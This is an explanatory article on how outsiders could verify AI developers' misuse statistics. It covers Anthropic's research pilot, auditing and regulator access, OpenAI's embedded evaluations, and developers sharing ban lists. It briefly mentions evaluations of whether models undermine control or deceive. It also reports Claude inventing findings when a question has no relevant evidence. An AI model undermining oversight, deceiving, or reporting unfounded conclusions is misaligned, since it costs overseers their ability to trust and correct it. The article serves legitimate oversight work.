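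Anthropic's contracts let it review the work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the teams had described the method, but the teams could publish their findings even if the company disliked them. It also released the same results that the teams received.

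The studies were about ordinary use. The Stanford team found that over half of conversations involved work that affected other people or was hard to undo, more than earlier research had suggested. Oxford's early results link Claude's refusals and disagreement to users pushing back. That doesn't show the refusals were wrong, since a fraudster might push back too.

Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run. It began working with the teams in February, and two of the three were still finishing their write-ups when it published the results in August.

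The wording of the questions caused a more serious problem. Claude answers every question for every conversation, even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. In an example from Anthropic, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might decide that someone dislikes it because they asked for book recommendations. If researchers asked what the user had done wrong, Claude would find fault even in conversations where the user had done nothing wrong. Anthropic recommends letting Claude answer "nothing notable".

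Anthropic's own staff refine their questions over several weeks. The outside teams couldn't do that, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. But WildChat's users chat more casually and do more creative writing than Claude's users. As a result, some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on the real data, and nobody could read the underlying conversations to find the mistakes.

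A study like this could estimate how common a kind of misuse is without relying on the company's monitor. Researchers might ask whether the user was trying to defraud somebody, with "no" as a possible answer. If one conversation in 10,000 involved fraud, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 cases, though chance could easily make it 16 or 37. A group that small might fall below the minimum size for release, so the rule that protects users could keep the estimate from being published.

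The sample also left out people who use Claude through the API or a business plan. Someone sending fraudulent emails in bulk might well prefer the API, so a low rate of fraud on the chat site wouldn't show that fraud was rare across the company's products.

### The company still controls the data

An obvious objection to the pilot is that Anthropic controlled nearly everything except the questions and the conclusions. It chose the partners, partly because it already knew and trusted them. It drew the samples, ran the analysis on its own servers with its own model, and paid for it. Its staff reviewed every group before release and had the final say on what to share.

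The researchers had to trust that the samples were random and that Anthropic removed only the groups its rules covered. They couldn't check the company's reasons for removing a group without seeing the material. Other researchers can reanalyse the published results, but they face the same limits.

This doesn't suggest that Anthropic interfered with the results. It had agreed in advance that the teams could publish unwelcome findings, and an outside privacy audit found no way to identify a user from the data. But someone studying misuse would have more reason to worry about interference, because an embarrassing result would reflect directly on the company's safeguards.

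Anthropic could partly answer the objection without giving anyone raw conversations. An outside auditor could choose the random numbers that select the sample and watch the company run the analysis. The auditor could also add a few hundred test conversations with known contents and check whether the analysis categorized them correctly. These checks would not show whether the company had left conversations out of the pool, so the auditor would also need to compare the pool's size with other records, such as the company's computing logs.

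### Showing more to fewer people

A developer can give detailed evidence to a small group and publish only the group's conclusions. Different kinds of groups can check different things, and each creates its own risk of a leak.

| Who gets access | What they could verify | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Exact counts, and whether companies count in the same way | The weaknesses of several developers at once |
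| Independent auditors | Whether a particular published claim is true | Detection rates by category, and how the monitor works |
| Vetted researchers | How common a kind of misuse is | Details of users in small groups |
| Other developers | Whether they missed people whom another company caught | The identities of banned users, including those banned by mistake |

A regulator with the right legal powers can require every company to report figures in the same form, including figures they would rather not share. This could show, for instance, whether one developer looks safer only because it counts warnings and bans together. But anyone who broke into the regulator's files could compare the developers' weak points and choose which one to target. Some users also have reason to fear their own government, so a regulator checking totals should receive rates and test results rather than conversations.

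Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, but some companies have already begun giving outsiders access. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Six of Apollo Research's staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine attempts to control them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

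Those two projects are about how models behave, not how often people misuse them, but the same arrangement could test a misuse figure. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. For example, a developer could claim that its monitor catches at least half of the test cases in every category. An auditor could write the tests, run them and publish only whether the claim was true. Customers would then have better evidence than the company's word, and attackers would learn very little.

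The auditor would need enough access to notice if the company had changed what it counted. In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say the program falls well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that the industry has no standards yet for such work.

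Von Arx's point about employees applies strongly to misuse statistics. An auditor can recalculate a total from the records, but an employee is more likely to mention that the team stopped reviewing one kind of flag in June. Apollo did at least secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to judge how far to trust its conclusions.

The auditors also need to be independent, and few organizations can do this work. METR is one of OpenAI's four assessors and was also one of Anthropic's three research partners. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on several studies. An organization that depends on companies for access may hesitate to criticize them. This is a good reason for a regulator, rather than the company, to appoint the auditor.

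**Vetted researchers.** Article 40 of the Digital Services Act already lets researchers who want to study risks to society in the EU apply to a national regulator for a company's internal data. They have to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves the request, the company has to provide the data. The company can ask for changes if access would seriously weaken the security of its service or expose trade secrets, but the regulator decides.

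This right answers much of the objection to Anthropic's pilot, because the company does not choose the researchers or make the final decision about what they see. However, it covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large, usually those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Bing has had that status since 2023. A company with a smaller chatbot can refuse such requests, however often people misuse the chatbot.

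Researchers with access to individual records could check much more than the three pilot teams could, including whether a model had labelled conversations correctly. But they could also recognize someone they knew. Letting them read samples in a secure room, without copying them, would reduce that risk. Anything they published would still need the usual protections for small groups.

AI developers have a practical reason to share information with each other, because people who misuse one model often use several, and a ban by one developer does little to stop those who do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports finding this use of several models increasingly often. One example is a probable Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models.

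Sharing also lets a developer test its own monitor. Suppose one company sends another a list of scammers it has banned, and the second company finds that 80 of them also used its product for scams. If the second company had already caught 36 of them, its detection rate for this group is 45%. Its rate for all scammers is probably lower, because people who are easy for one monitor to catch are likely to be easy for another.

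To make the comparison, though, the companies have to exchange something that identifies users, such as email addresses. They can scramble the addresses so that each company recognizes only those it already has, but a company still learns from a match that the other suspects its customer. Someone banned by mistake on one service could then be banned on others. If Anthropic had immediately shared every ban it made in the first half of 2026, it would later have had to retract 42,000 of those reports.
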